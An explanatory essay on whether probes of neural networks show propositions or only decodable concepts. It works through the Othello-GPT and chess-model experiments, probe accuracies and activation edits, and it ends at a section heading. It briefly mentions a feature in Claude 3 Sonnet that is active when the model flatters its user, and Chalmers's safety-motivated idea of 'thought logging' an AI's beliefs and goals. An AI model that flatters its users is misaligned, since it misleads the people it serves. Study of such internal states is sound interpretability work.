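# Whether probing shows propositions or only decodable concepts in neural networks

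## What a probe is, and what concepts, propositions and representations are

Probing is a method for studying the internal activity of an artificial neural network. A researcher records the activity on many inputs, labels each input for some property of interest, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activity alone. If the probe also succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activity carries information about the property. Researchers in natural language processing took up the method around 2015, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of networks. They first used it to test whether a layer's activity revealed syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Probes now have more ambitious targets, and predict whether a statement is true or which disc lies on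 which square of an Othello board.

The newer results fit both strong and weak descriptions. If a probe can tell positions with a black disc on e4 from positions without one, a strong description is that the network represents *that there is a black disc on e4*. That is a proposition, the kind of thing a person can believe or doubt. Choosing between this description and weaker ones takes some vocabulary from computer science and philosophy.

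### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of units, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The activations are the units' outputs for a particular input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

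Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds two things to that vector. An attention module brings in information from other tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model connect "it" with the class. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token position at a time, then transforms what it finds there. The vector after the second layer is therefore

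h₂ = h₁ + attention output + MLP output

and the vector at any depth is the original one plus everything that the modules have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream.

A probe on a language model usually reads the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The last token of the prompt is a popular choice because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models encode the direction of cause and effect, also points out that the model produces its next word from the final layer's vector at this position. It explains that a probe at an earlier layer reads the same running sum before the later layers have added to it.

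### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes". Training searches for the w and b that make the fewest or smallest errors on the labelled examples, and it leaves the network itself alone. With small changes the same recipe can sort inputs into many classes or predict a number.

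Suppose a layer has only two units, and a researcher shows the network four pictures. Two pictures of cats produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two pictures of other things produce (2, 2) and (4, 4). Neither unit separates the cats from the other pictures by itself. On the first unit, the values 2, 3, 4, 5 belong to other, cat, other, cat, and the second unit is just as mixed. But a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1 gives both cats a score of 1 and both other pictures a score of −1. It also classifies two held-out pictures correctly, giving a new cat at (6, 3) a score of 2 and a teapot at (3, 4) a score of −2. A real study would use far more pictures and dimensions. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations along which cats differ from the other pictures.

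Some properties have no such direction. Suppose a network receives two pictures. Its first unit is 1 if the left picture shows a cat and −1 if it does not, and its second unit does the same for the right picture. A probe for whether the pictures match, meaning that both show a cat or neither does, should answer yes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and no at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the two "yes" points require w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b to be positive. Their sum is 2b, so b must be positive. The two "no" points require w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative. Their sum is also 2b, so b would have to be negative too, and therefore no linear probe can decode whether the pictures match.

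A nonlinear probe, which has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the score, can separate the matching pairs from the others. Two hidden units are enough here. The first outputs the sum of the activations if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The second does the same with the negative of the sum. Adding the two outputs and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1 for the matching pairs and −1 for the others.

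In this example, though, the network recorded what was on the left and what was on the right, and the probe compared them. This is the standard worry about powerful probes, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple ones, because high accuracy from a complex probe may only mean that one can compute the property from the activations. A linear probe also computes something, but it can do much less of the computation itself.

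Every probe depends on its labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a labelling function that assigns each input a value for the concept, and lists choosing data for well-defined concepts among the method's main difficulties. For example, if all the cats in the training pictures are indoors, a probe trained to detect cats may detect indoor scenes instead.

### Concepts and propositions

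*Cat* is a concept, and by itself it is neither true nor false. *The cat is on the mat* is a proposition, which is true or false depending on where the cat is. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, describes concepts as the elements of thought that a thinker can recombine. Many theorists hold that anyone who has the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. These combined thoughts can be true or false.

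Researchers who study neural networks often use "concept" more loosely. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. Their definition doesn't require that the units combine. This looser usage can mislead. For example, researchers at Anthropic found an internal feature of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. But as the philosopher David Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, as a person can. The feature may therefore mark a trait of the model rather than a concept the model has.

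*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives an example of why the difference between concepts and propositions matters in practice. Suppose a method shows that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in an AI system. The system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Detecting *don't* as well would distinguish these two, but a longer list of concepts can still be ambiguous. For example, *kill, help, humans, don't* fits both "help humans, don't kill them" and "kill humans, don't help them". The list doesn't show how the concepts go together. Philosophers and computer scientists call whatever joins them *binding*.

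Researchers can also label inputs by whether a whole proposition is true. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives an example in which the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" are labeled "true" and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" are labeled "false". The probe is not given the sentences themselves. Labeling activations this way does not show that anything in the network corresponds to a proposition.

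### Five claims to keep apart

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation pattern that correlates with an input a "representation". Philosophers mostly require more, as Millière and Buckner explain. An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can misrepresent the thing. If both flies and bees trigger a certain neural state in a frog, one could say that the state represents flies-or-bees and is always accurate. To say that it represents flies and sometimes misrepresents bees as flies, one needs an account of what the state is *supposed* to track. Many philosophers base this account on the history of evolution or learning that produced the state. Harding has turned these conditions into tests for language models. Researchers usually test whether a network uses the information by editing its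 activations, an intervention that should change the output in a predictable way if the network relies on them.

With that in hand, one can separate five things that a probing result might be taken to show:

1. The property is *decodable*: a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the activations.
2. The network *represents* it: an internal state carries the information, the network uses the state as carrying it, and the state can be wrong.
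3. The state has *propositional content*: things have to be a certain way for it to be true.
4. The state has *propositional structure*: it has parts that stand for the constituents of the proposition, that can recur in other propositions and that join in a definite way.
5. The network holds an *attitude* to the proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it.

For example, a model might read very short stories about a household, and a probe might predict from the model's residual stream whether the cat is on the mat when the story ends.

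Suppose this model was trained only to tell English stories from Dutch ones. Its activations may still carry traces of the words it has read, and stories that end with the cat on the mat tend to contain the word "mat". The probe may therefore do well even though the cat's location is irrelevant to the model's task. A second probe given only word counts would reveal this by doing nearly as well. Its score is the *floor* that any interesting result has to beat. Probes on real networks give similar results. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), linear probes on a transformer trained for arithmetic predicted a quotient that would be a natural intermediate step, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Yet some of the intermediate quantities were substantially decodable before training, when the network could not have learned to represent anything. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced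 the features that produce a probe's score in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that these features hardly overlap with those that produce the models' own text.

Suppose the model instead writes the next sentence of the story. It has a pattern of activity for cats, which later layers use to make "purred" more likely than "barked". The pattern sometimes appears by mistake, perhaps in response to a man named Tom. It represents cats, but it is the same whether the cat is on the mat, the cat is not on the mat, or somebody in the story is asking where the cat has gone. It has no truth value, so it lacks propositional content.

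How can a state that is neither true nor false be wrong? Shea distinguishes what a concept refers to from what a thinker applies it to. The pattern refers to cats throughout, and the mistake is applying it to Tom. A critic could reply that applying the concept already represents the proposition *this is a cat*. That reply seems right, or at least hard to resist, for a network that sorts pictures one at a time, and the second and third claims differ little there. The reply is much less plausible for text, which can mention cats without saying anything about them.

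Propositional content does not require structure either. The model might answer questions about the story using a single state that switches on when the cat is on the mat. That state can be true or false of the story, even if the state for *the dog is on the mat* is a wholly different pattern, with no common part for the mat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a hypothetical organism built this way, with a state alpha that indicates P and a state beta that indicates P and Q, where alpha and beta have nothing in common except what they are about. With a hundred things and a hundred places, this design needs ten thousand unrelated states, while a structured system could use two hundred parts and a way of joining them. That difference is a reason to expect structure in a system that handles many facts, but it does not prove that any particular network has it.

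Finally, suppose the model has states with parts for the cat, the mat and being on something, which it can rearrange to represent the mat on the cat. If it translates stories into French, it may form the state for *the cat is on the mat* when it reads "Anna dreamt that the cat was on the mat", without believing that the cat is on the mat or aiming to put it there. On the representational view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a state is a belief only if it plays a belief-like role, so it must be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Chalmers gives the example of a system that represents *Australians are unsuccessful*, which could be its view of the world, a supposition it is trying out, or its goal.

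The later claims do not necessarily imply the earlier ones. Dispositionalists about belief, for instance, hold that believing something means being disposed to act and react as if it were true, whatever goes on inside. They could accept the fifth claim about a system without caring whether the middle three are true. A failed probe also does not refute the second claim, since the network may encode the property in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.

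### Two accounts of what a proposition is

What would count as finding a proposition in a network depends partly on what propositions are, and philosophers disagree about that. The entry "Propositions" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis's suspicion that the notion is "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata". It then stipulates that propositions are the things people can share as objects of attitudes such as belief, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. There are two main accounts of what fills that role.

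On one account, propositions are structured wholes. *Jason loves Patty* has Jason, loving and Patty as constituents, and something binds them in a way that mirrors the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) writes this as [j[L[p]]]. Swapping the two people gives a different proposition with the same constituents. Some supporters say Jason himself is a constituent, while on the version that Chalmers calls standard, the constituents are concepts. On either version, one can recover the constituents from the proposition.

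The rival account grew out of the logic of possibility and necessity in the late 1950s and 1960s. On this account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Suppose there are only a cat and a dog, and each is either on the mat or on the chair. That makes four worlds. *The cat is on the mat* is the set of two of them, one with the dog also on the mat and one with the dog on the chair. *The cat is not on the chair* is true in the same two worlds, so on this account it is the same proposition, and nothing in the set shows whether it was described using the mat or using the chair and a negation. The members of the set are whole worlds rather than the cat, the mat or the relation of being on something, so the set has no parts that a probe could look for.

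The account has a well-known problem. All necessary truths hold in every world, so on this account they are the same proposition, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Many philosophers adopted structured propositions for this reason.

A probe trained on true-or-false labels cannot distinguish between propositions that hold for the same training inputs, even if they are not equivalent, because they give those inputs the same labels. Friedman and Duede worry that a probe for truth might equally be a probe for what experts widely believe, because the two labels could agree on nearly every sentence in the data.

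The dispute about propositions does not settle what is inside a network, because a proposition and the state that carries it can differ in structure. Written sentences have words as parts even if propositions are sets of worlds, and a state like alpha has no parts even if the proposition it carries has several. The choice of account does change the standard of evidence. If propositions are sets of worlds, propositional content may require only a state that is on in the right situations and that the network uses accordingly. Someone who thinks that propositions are structured will also want to know what makes the state about the cat and the mat rather than the cat and the chair. Chalmers leaves room for both accounts, and includes map-like states whose contents one specifies as sets of worlds or spatial layouts.

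There are four main views of what probing shows. Chalmers defends the most generous, that a state is propositional in a broad sense if researchers can both decode it and edit it with the expected effects. Sceptics about probing hold that a probe by itself shows only that information is decodable. Others accept that networks represent facts but deny that they do so in a sentence-like format, and suggest maps and other formats as better models. Friedman and Duede argue that attitudes such as belief can be identified only from how a system behaves across many settings, so probing its internal states cannot settle whether it has them. These views disagree about whether the network uses what a probe decodes, whether it joins the decoded concepts into propositions, and whether the resulting contents behave as beliefs do, for example under negation.

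## What the Othello and chess experiments did and found

All four views appeal to a series of experiments in which researchers trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and then probed its activations for the state of the board. In the original experiment, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns to continue sequences only picks up correlations among the symbols or also models the process that produces them. A board game suits this question because the rules and the list of moves determine the board, which gives the probes exact labels. Othello has simpler rules than chess, but far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

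### Why the board has to be computed

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Li and colleagues label the rows with letters and the columns with numbers. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player has to place a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more enemy discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes.

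Suppose a game opens with C5, C4 and D3. Black's disc on C5 encloses the white disc on D5 between itself and the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. White's disc on C4 then encloses D4 between itself and E4, so D4 turns white. Black's disc on D3 encloses D4 between itself and D5, so D4 turns black again. D4 has changed colour twice without appearing in the list of moves. It can't appear there in any game, because the four centre squares are full from the start.

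White's legal replies depend on the colour of D4, and finding that colour means working out what each earlier move enclosed. Finding whether a square is occupied is far easier, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. A programmer would keep a board and update it after every move, but a transformer with only eight layers can't make sixty updates in sequence for a sixty-move game.

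### The network and its 64 probes

Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games by choosing legal moves at random. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, to predict the next move in these games. Its vocabulary has sixty tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The network receives no picture of the board or statement of the rules, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. They also trained a version on about 140,000 games by human players.

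On new games, the Othello model trained on random play ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the model trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02%.

They then trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty, using the activations at the last move of an unfinished game. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. About 47% of squares were occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is only slightly worse than the linear probes.

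Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did much better. At the seventh layer, their error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one. This comparison partly answers the worry that a nonlinear probe might compute the board position itself. The activations of an untrained network also carry traces of the moves, so a probe that could compute the flips from such traces should have done well there too, but the hidden layer improved the untrained scores by only one to three percentage points. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a different baseline, measuring how much of the board one can predict from the moves without computing any flips.

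### Flipping a disc in the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions depend on the decoded board by changing the activations until the probe decoded a different board. For example, after Black opens with C5, Black has discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5, and White has one on E4. White can play C4, C6 or E6. If D4 were white, C4 would be illegal, and White could play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6. No legal game can reach this altered board, because the opening move always leaves four black discs and one white one.

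An edit that turns D4 white works as follows:

1. The researchers run the network on the real list of moves up to the fourth layer, and take the activation vector x at the last move.
2. They compute a loss L, which is large when the probe's answer for D4 is far from "white". They then change the activations in the direction that reduces it, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Training a probe uses the same kind of calculation, but here the probe stays fixed and the activations change. They repeat the step until the probe reads D4 as white.
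3. They put the edited vector back and run the next layer. That layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still fit the real board, and it tends to turn the disc black again. The researchers therefore repeat the edit after every layer up to the last.
4. They compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If N moves are legal there, they take the network's N most probable moves, and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that are missing.

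In the example, N is 5. A network unaffected by the edit would still have C4 among its top five moves and so would leave out at least one legal move, making its error at least 2.

The researchers tested 1,000 edits that produced boards a legal game can reach. Measured against the edited boards, the network's predictions had an average error of 2.68 before the edits and 0.12 after. Each illegal move in the top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves, displaces a legal one and so counts twice. An error of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong choice in every 17 positions. For another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edits thus worked at least as well on boards that appear in no training game, for which the network cannot have learned the usual next moves.

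The researchers also flipped each disc in turn and recorded how the probability of the network's top predicted move changed. In the network trained on random games, the discs with large effects were mostly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other discs mattered too, as expected if it had learned to predict strategic moves.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

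Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* how he overturned this conclusion in a few days. He found a neuron that was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rules treat the players alike, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to that player and "theirs" for the opponent's.

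The opening C5, C4, D3 shows how different the two labellings are:

| Square | After C5 (White to move) | After C4 (Black to move) | After D3 (White to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, theirs | black, mine | black, theirs |
| E4 | white, mine | white, theirs | white, mine |
| D4 | black, theirs | white, theirs | black, theirs |
| C4 | empty | white, theirs | white, mine |

The disc on C5 stays black, but its new label changes with every move. The disc on D4 flips twice and is "theirs" throughout.

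This explains why the linear probes failed. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is, and let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". The disc is black when t and m match and white when they differ. No linear probe can decode a match from two such values, as in the earlier example of the two cat pictures. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes had learned to extract t and m and compare them. Linear probes could still tell empty squares from occupied ones, so their error rate was close to that of guessing only the colours.

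With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes were 99.6% accurate at the seventh layer, compared with 74.8% for linear probes with colour labels. Even at the first layer, they were 90.9% accurate. Their baseline for an untrained network, about 35%, is less helpful because a probe could beat it by always answering "empty".

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence for the new labels without using board probes. Some attention heads (the parallel units in an attention module) take in information only from every other move, and so from only one player's moves.

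The linear code made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. On a test like the original one, this reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the original method's 0.12. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. Another set of linear probes detected which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of these discs made the network's predictions fit a board on which that disc had not flipped, and reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49.

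Li and colleagues chose labels that seem natural to a person looking at a board, and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" in this way. They give the example of a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description may be more natural because the law of gravity uses squared distance.

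The relabelling also changes which proposition is the best candidate for what the network represents. The linear direction for e4 fits *the player to move has a disc on e4* better than *there is a black disc on e4*. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can get from one to the other, but they are different propositions because one can be true while the other is false.

### Where the edits fail

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and confirmed the effect of the labels. In their eight-layer network, linear probes were about 75% accurate with colour labels and up to 99.5% accurate with the new labels. They then took a position with two possible moves, A and B, ran the network on the game with move B, and changed the activations at a single layer to fit the board after move A. If the network used the decoded board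 at that layer, its predictions should then have resembled those it made after move A.

This mostly worked in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, although the probes were about as accurate there as anywhere. Li and colleagues had found that edits confined to the deepest layers leave too little computation for the predictions to adapt, so the network may have finished using the board by then, rather than ignored it throughout.

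The smallest networks are a clearer case of a network carrying information it does not use. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one layer, the smallest of which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from these networks about as accurately as from the first layer of the large network (91%), but editing the decoded board did not change the predictions in the expected way. In a network with four layers and one attention head, such edits had much the same effect as in the large network.

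Later in the game, the evidence is mixed even for the large network. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal predictions sometimes came in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Perhaps the network has shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. But edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the error from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that several mechanisms contribute to the same prediction.

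Baldwin found in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that an edit can change more than its target. In Baldwin's replication, adding a direction at a single layer was often enough to flip a disc, and could even put a disc on an empty square. But when Baldwin tried to turn the disc on A1 from white to black, the disc on B2 also turned black, and the network gave too little probability to B4, a legal move. Its predictions fitted the board that the probes read after the edit, but not the board that Baldwin had intended. Baldwin could not tell whether the network's own directions for A1 and B2 overlap or the probe had learned that B2 is a weak clue to A1.

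Baldwin also replaced the entire activation vector at the last move with one calculated backwards from a desired board. This should have destroyed anything in the vector that the board probes do not capture. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after the fourth and fifth layers. In a typical case, the network still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though its probabilities were uneven. When Baldwin edited whose turn it was, the later layers rebuilt most of the board with the colours exchanged, but made mistakes. In one case these mistakes led the network to predict two illegal moves alongside the legal ones.

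Nanda calls the edits the weakest part of his original write-up because he had to adjust their strength from case to case, and the moves an edit made legal often got less probability than the other legal moves. He and his colleagues addressed with a later benchmark the complaint that he had tried only a few positions. But the benchmark measures which moves rank highest, so it would not detect uneven probabilities among them.

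### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 random games, the error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates were between 3% and 6%, even with all the random games.

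Yuan and Søgaard call their main test "unsupervised grounding". Unlike probing, it involves finding a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, without using information about which activations came from the same point in the same game. They trained a second network to distinguish the mapped activations from real ones, and adjusted the map until the network could no longer do so. After refining the map, they measured how closely the mapped activations pointed in the same directions as the other model's.

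The abstract reports up to 99% accuracy for this test and presents it as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. The results listed in the paper are cosine similarities, which range from 73% to 97% (100% means exactly the same direction). High similarity shows that two models organise their activations in similar ways, but the similarity could reflect the latest move or the length of the game as well as the board. The models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2% on random games, yet each still chose illegal moves about a third of the time. These similarities therefore don't seem to be better evidence of an accurate board than the results of a probe that reads the board square by square.

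In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line flip. In another, enclosed discs disappear. Linear probes with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked in every variant. In networks trained on two games at once, editing the network's representation of the board in one game worked nearly as well with the other game's probe directions as with its own. A third variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the ordinary and scrambled games were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98. The same procedure gave only 0.68 for random directions.

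With the variants, one list of moves can also have two correct boards, because many lists are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the game where only the end discs flip, but leave a different board in each game. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between the rules to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. Among moves legal in exactly one of the two games, the unedited network gave 48% of the probability to those legal in ordinary Othello. Editing these components raised that share to 68%, or reduced it to 1% when the edit favoured the other game. So whatever the probes read in these networks depends on which rules the network applies as well as on the list of moves.

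Probes can decode facts about moves too. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT could separate legal moves from illegal ones and could also tell apart three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that enclose nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% late in the game. The network's near-perfect score on legal moves misses this because it considers only the most probable move. They did not test whether editing the directions the probes found would change the network's predictions.

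A network's skill at Othello may also fail to carry over to new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took networks that had learned to make legal Othello moves nearly all the time, trained them further on small new datasets, and found that they did not generalise in ways consistent with the board. Other papers examine the inside of Othello-GPT in finer detail. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for single neurons that follow local rules, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines whether the directions for the 64 squares share parts.

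### Chess

The successful Othello edits used networks trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether the method would also work with human games. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The networks read the standard written record of a game one character at a time and predict the next character. The larger network, with 16 layers, produced legal moves 99.8% of the time. Each of 100 sampled games had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't just repeating games it had been trained on.

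A chess probe needs 13 labels for each square: six kinds of piece for each player, and "empty". Karvonen again labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The best linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the trained network and 74.7% on an untrained one. The untrained score is high because many squares in chess are easy to guess, and the difference is clearer for individual pieces. On a measure that combines missed pieces and false alarms, the probes for the opponent's queen scored 0.986 on the trained network and 0.576 on the untrained one.

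Karvonen's edits were meant to remove a piece that the network was about to move. For example, subtracting the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" should make the network choose a move that is legal without that pawn. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, mostly because the network still moved the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. The share of moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because the network sometimes moved another piece onto the square that it treated as vacant. One would expect this drop if the edit removed the piece.

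The edits had side effects here too. After Karvonen removed one pawn, the probes read the other pawns less distinctly. Success also depended on the layer, with single-layer edits to the eight-layer network working 7.7% of the time at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the last.

A linear probe could detect the players' skill from the activations, as well as the board. It told games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the activations for strong and weak players, and added it to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

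General-purpose language models have some of this information too. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) trained 737 linear probes for facts about chess positions on off-the-shelf Qwen and Mistral models given written records of games. It concluded that such models learn a representation of chess without special training.

In a larger study of chess networks, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion, that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their networks. They trained 24 networks on six sets of games and had several adversaries play against them. An adversary makes only legal moves, but chooses them to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest one succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. Another chose the moves after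 which a linear probe decoded the board least accurately. If a network relied on the decoded board, this adversary should provoke more illegal moves than one that plays at random. It provoked fewer against all twelve networks trained on random games. For instance, it succeeded in 54% of games against one of the networks trained on ten million games, compared with 67% for random play.

This conflicts less with the earlier edits than it may seem, because the probes here read the last layer, where the edits of Hazineh and colleagues had no effect and Karvonen's succeeded only half as often as at the best layer. A network could use a board representation in its middle layers and still carry an unused copy in its last layer. Testing this would require running the same adversary with probes on the middle layers of the same 24 networks.

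## The view that decoded and editable states are propositional states

Chalmers accepts that ordinary probing finds concepts rather than propositions. If a probe recognises activations produced by pictures of cats, for example, that suggests only that the activations represent *cat*. He calls the search for such concepts conceptual interpretability. He argues for propositional interpretability, which explains a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as its beliefs and aims.

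He thinks probes can also help with this project if researchers label activations by whether a proposition is true. He interprets a probe for *there is a black tile on e4* as decoding a proposition from Othello-GPT, and he takes its success to suggest that the network has attitudes that model the board. He thinks the successful edits make "a stronger case that the system really has a propositional attitude" with that content.

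Chalmers wants to find attitudes partly for safety, since it matters whether a system believes that a war has begun or has a war as its goal. His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system takes a description of an AI system's computations and lists the AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

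### Content from information and use

Even if a probe can decode something from a network, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content to conclude that the network represents it. Philosophers have proposed many such theories, but according to Chalmers most of them rely on information, use or both.

Information-based theories explain what a state represents by what causes it. For example, a neuron represents edges at a certain angle because it fires when such edges are present. Usually, only correlations that hold under certain conditions count, such as the conditions in which the system evolved or learned. Use-based theories explain what a state represents by its effects. If amplifying a pattern of activity makes a model talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

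Chalmers wants both information and use because neither is sufficient alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as *addition* or *democracy*. Use works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has.

Probes provide evidence about what information a model contains, and edits provide evidence about how the model uses it. Chalmers describes another method, causal tracing, which relies almost entirely on evidence of use. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scramble the activations for the tower's name, and then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". They can then alter the layer that matters most so that the model answers "Rome". The altered model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. This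 suggests a changed belief, but the model does not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

The Othello experiments provide evidence from both decoding and editing, which together make a good case that the decoded content is a proposition. If a state stood only for the square e4, there would be no reason for it to differ between boards with a black disc there and boards with a white one. If it stood only for black discs, it would be active on nearly every board. The state the probe picks out varies with whether e4 is black, and editing it changes the model's predictions to match the opposite answer. Such a state is most simply described as true of some boards and false of others. The same argument works with Nanda's labels.

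A sceptic could still say that it is an accident that the state both carries information and is used by the network. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, connects the two facts with a theory from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a state represents a feature of the world if it reliably indicates the feature and the system came to use the state *because* it does. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and an engineer wired the strip to the boiler for that reason. In an animal that learns to reach for fruit, learning makes the connection instead. Grzankowski suggests that training could do the same in a neural network, and that Othello-GPT meets Dretske's standard if the original researchers interpreted their results correctly. The edits don't test this history directly, but it is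 hard to see why else training would have produced a state that tracks the disc on e4 and affects the predictions in the right way.

Grzankowski also asks what the network could be indicating, since it has never had contact with a board. He considers the possibility that it represents the Othello board as an abstract object rather than any physical board. That seems the natural answer for the network trained on random games, because a computer generated those games without a physical board.

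### Propositions about beakers, chests and keys

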